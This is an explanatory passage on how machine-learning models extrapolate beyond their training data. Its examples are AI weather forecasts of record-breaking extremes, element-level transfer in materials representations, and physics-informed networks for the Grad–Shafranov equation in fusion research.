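Another way to test extrapolation is to evaluate trained models on weather that later breaks records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land location and calendar month. They collected every value in 2020 that went beyond these limits. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for many heat records because it covers neighbouring locations.

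Over a whole year, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were mostly more accurate than HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if something capped their predictions near the old record. HRES has no such cap because it solves equations that still hold when a record is broken. The results for 2018 were the same.

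These errors could also arise without a cap. The AI models give a single forecast and are mostly trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees and the same conditions lead equally often to 38 and 42. The best single forecast is then 40, which is 2 degrees too low on the days that reach 42, and only those days count as records. This kind of error grows as outcomes become more extreme, even for a model that extrapolates perfectly.

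Because selecting days by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the AI models' errors came from a cap or from averaging.

Probabilistic AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with record-breaking extremes because they train on the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 suggest otherwise. *Beyond the record* (2026) tested probabilistic AI forecasts on records set in 2022, and its findings contradict the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Single-forecast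 AI models may also have contained more information about extremes than their errors suggested. *Beyond the record* cites a finding that these models often contained more of it than HRES did, after the same statistical correction was applied to every model.

These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A record for one place and month usually has precedents elsewhere. A temperature that breaks the May record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, so a model that transfers across regions can often forecast it. The cyclone experiment removed strong cyclones from the training data everywhere, so the model had no precedents from any region. Averaging alone can't explain its failure, because networks with the same training objective succeeded when their data included strong cyclones. But Sun and colleagues retrained only FourCastNet, an early model that gives single forecasts, and nobody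 has reported the same experiment with a recent probabilistic model.

Tests that remove nothing from the training data show how well recent models handle rare storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 tropical cyclones. A model called FGN predicted position better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It still underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5, which the models were trained on, also underestimates these winds, so the error may come from the training data.

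Changing the training data seems to reduce the problem. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of position, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later. Its inputs are far coarser than those of regional models, so a coarse grid alone does not explain the weak winds in earlier AI forecasts.

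### Bringing a warmer climate inside the range

As the whole climate warms, there are fewer precedents from other regions, especially for the hottest places. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that climate projection is more than weather forecasting over longer periods. Forecasters can check a weather model within days, but a climate model has to predict the response to conditions nobody has observed, such as future levels of greenhouse gases.

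AI weather models keep some short-term skill when they start from a warmer atmosphere, but as the forecast continues they drift back towards the climate of their training data and lose the added warmth. *WIND* (2026) counters this by holding the global average temperature at the warmer level throughout the forecast, while the model generates the local weather. In one test, a storm's centre stayed in place and wind speeds changed by less than 1%, which shows that the correction doesn't disrupt the weather pattern. The test can't confirm that the forecast is right for a warmer world, because there is no observed storm from such a world to compare it with.

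Another approach is to change the inputs so that their values in a warmer climate stay within the training range. Beucler and colleagues proposed this in 2024. For example, they replaced specific humidity (grams of water vapour per kilogram of air) with relative humidity (water vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold).

If the warmest air in the training data is at 30 °C, no training example has more than about 27 grams of vapour per kilogram of air, the most that air can hold at that temperature and normal pressure. At 34 °C the limit is about 34 grams, so air with 30 grams is possible but outside the training range of specific humidity. Its relative humidity is about 90%, which is common in today's climate. If the network uses relative humidity instead, its readout only has to interpolate, as it did when sine and cosine mapped new angles onto a circle the training data already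 covered.

As with the circle, this works only if inputs that now look alike need the same answer. Relative humidity works for predicting whether a cloud will form, because vapour starts to condense near 100% at any temperature, but not for predicting how much water will condense. Cooling saturated air from 30 to 25 °C releases about 7 grams per kilogram, while cooling it from 34 to 29 °C releases about 8.5. A network given only relative humidity would have to return the same amount for both. Adding temperature as an input would separate them, but 34 °C is again outside the training range, so temperature needs its own suitable rescaling.

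### Chemical elements missing from the labelled data

Materials researchers often want to predict the properties of compounds containing an element for which they have no labelled examples. If each element had its own input, training on copper-free compounds would leave the weights for copper untrained, as with new symbols in a one-hot code. A representation that relates copper to other elements can avoid this problem if labelled compounds of those elements are available.

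Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, examined these two requirements separately. Their readouts predicted a compound's formation energy, which is the energy change when it forms from its elements, and its band gap, which largely determines how well it conducts electricity. They held out one element at a time, trained the readouts on compounds without it, and tested them on compounds in which it made up more than 40% of the atoms. Compounds with only a little of the held-out element were much easier to predict, and most models did almost as well on them as on familiar compounds.

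The study compared two representations. One consists of 273 hand-designed quantities, mostly based on properties of the elements, such as electronegativity. The other consists of 128 numbers from a frozen network that was pretrained as an interatomic potential, which is a model of the energy of an arrangement of atoms.

In the pretrained representation, compounds move in a nearly straight line, on average, as the share of one element rises. Xiao and Tadano fitted a direction v to this movement for each element and compared two elements X and Y by the cosine of the angle between their directions:

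A = (v_X · v_Y) / (‖v_X‖ ‖v_Y‖).

If adding copper moved the representation by (4, 3) and adding silver moved it by (3, 4), A would be 24/25, or 0.96. A readout that has learned how a property changes as silver is added can then make a reasonable prediction for copper. Calculating A doesn't require measuring the property.

For copper, the six most closely aligned elements were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium, all from copper's own column of the periodic table or the columns next to it. To test whether labelled compounds of closely aligned elements help a model predict the held-out element, Xiao and Tadano removed those compounds from training and measured how much the error grew. They kept the training set at 10,000 compounds, so the increase can't be due to having less data. The table gives the increase in error on the largest of three databases, in thousandths of an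 electronvolt (per atom for formation energy). For the designed quantities, they ranked the elements by the similarity of their properties instead of by alignment.

| Representation | Compounds removed | Formation energy | Band gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | six highest-ranked elements | 100–110 | 42–85 |
| Pretrained network | elements ranked 11 to 16 | under 5 | under 2 |
| Designed quantities | six highest-ranked elements | 55–100 | 46–53 |
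| Designed quantities | elements ranked 11 to 16 | under 7 | under 2 |

The ranges cover three kinds of readout, and the pattern was the same in the other two databases. With the pretrained representation, removing the elements from the same column of the periodic table reduced performance less than removing just the two best-aligned elements. The network had therefore learned relations between elements that the columns alone don't capture.

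This gives a way to diagnose a poor prediction. Either no other element behaves like the new one in the representation, or some do but lack labelled compounds, in which case measuring more of their compounds should help. Hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine seem to be examples of the first problem. Even their best-aligned elements were only weakly related to them, and prediction errors were generally higher for them than for sulphur, selenium and tellurium. However, alignment and error were only moderately linked across all held-out elements.

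The held-out elements were new to the readout but not to the pretrained network, which has a learned set of numbers for each element, including copper. The network probably helped because its own training data were broader, as with the frozen image encoders that worked for unfamiliar camera positions. The band gap is a cleaner test than the formation energy, because an interatomic potential has already learned from the energies of many compounds.

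### An equation as a training signal in fusion

A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma with a ring-shaped magnetic field. To control it, operators need to know the field inside the plasma. They can calculate this field from the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic force. In *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to replace a conventional solver for this equation. The solver took about 10 seconds per case, while the network took about a millisecond on a graphics processor.

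Its input is four numbers that describe the plasma's shape: two radii, the elongation (height relative to width) and the triangularity (how strongly the cross-section resembles a D). Its output is the magnetic flux at 16,261 grid points. The loss has the form

L = w · L_data + (1 − w) · L_physics.

The first term measures how much the network's output differs from the solver's answers. The second term needs no solved examples. To compute it, the training program inserts the network's output into the equation, estimates the derivatives from neighbouring grid points, and measures how much the two sides differ. It also checks the total current and the value at the plasma's edge.

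Ding and colleagues trained on 6,000 shapes and tested on 2,000 drawn from wider ranges. Elongation, for example, ran from 1 to 2.5 in training and from 0.5 to 3 in testing. The table gives the average error and, for the wider set, the standard deviation.

| Training signal | Error inside the range | Error on the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's answers only | 0.26% | 10.17% ± 14.36% |
| Equation only | 0.68% | 10.37% ± 12.28% |
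| Equation, plus the solver's answers at 100 points per shape | 0.48% | 4.76% ± 4.77% |

The combined method halved the error outside the training range. Using the equation alone brought no improvement there, although it reduced violations of the equation by a factor of almost 10,000 on test shapes inside the range.

The reason is probably that Ding and colleagues enforced the equation only for the 6,000 training shapes and kept the wider set for testing. The equation relates the values at different points of one plasma, but it doesn't directly relate the solution for one shape to the solution for another.

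A simpler equation makes this clear. Let u″(x) = −a, with u equal to zero at x = 0 and x = 1. The solution is a·x(1 − x)/2, which gives a/8 in the middle. Suppose a network trains on values of a from 1 to 2 and computes

(a + c·max(0, a − 2)) · x(1 − x)/2.

This satisfies the equation exactly for every a in the training range, whatever the constant c. But at a = 3, the value in the middle is (3 + c)/8 instead of 3/8, so it can be any number, depending on c. The added term is the same kind of kink past the boundary of the training range that makes ordinary training data ambiguous.

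It is less clear why the combination did better. The few solved points may have steered the training towards a solution that changes more smoothly with shape. But the supervised network also had a different training schedule, in which the learning rate fell at step 150 instead of at steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The paper also lists a single random seed. It is also uncertain how far the tests were from the training range, because the stated test range for the smaller radius is 0.5 to 2.0, but one published test case uses 0.1.

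The equation could be more useful if the training program also applied it to shapes from the wider set. In the simple example, checking a = 3 would immediately reveal the error, because u″ would be −(3 + c) instead of −3. This would extend the training range using only more computing time, without a solver having to supply the answer. The cyclone forecasters can't do this, because they have no equivalent equation that a network can check with as little computation for storms that have never happened.
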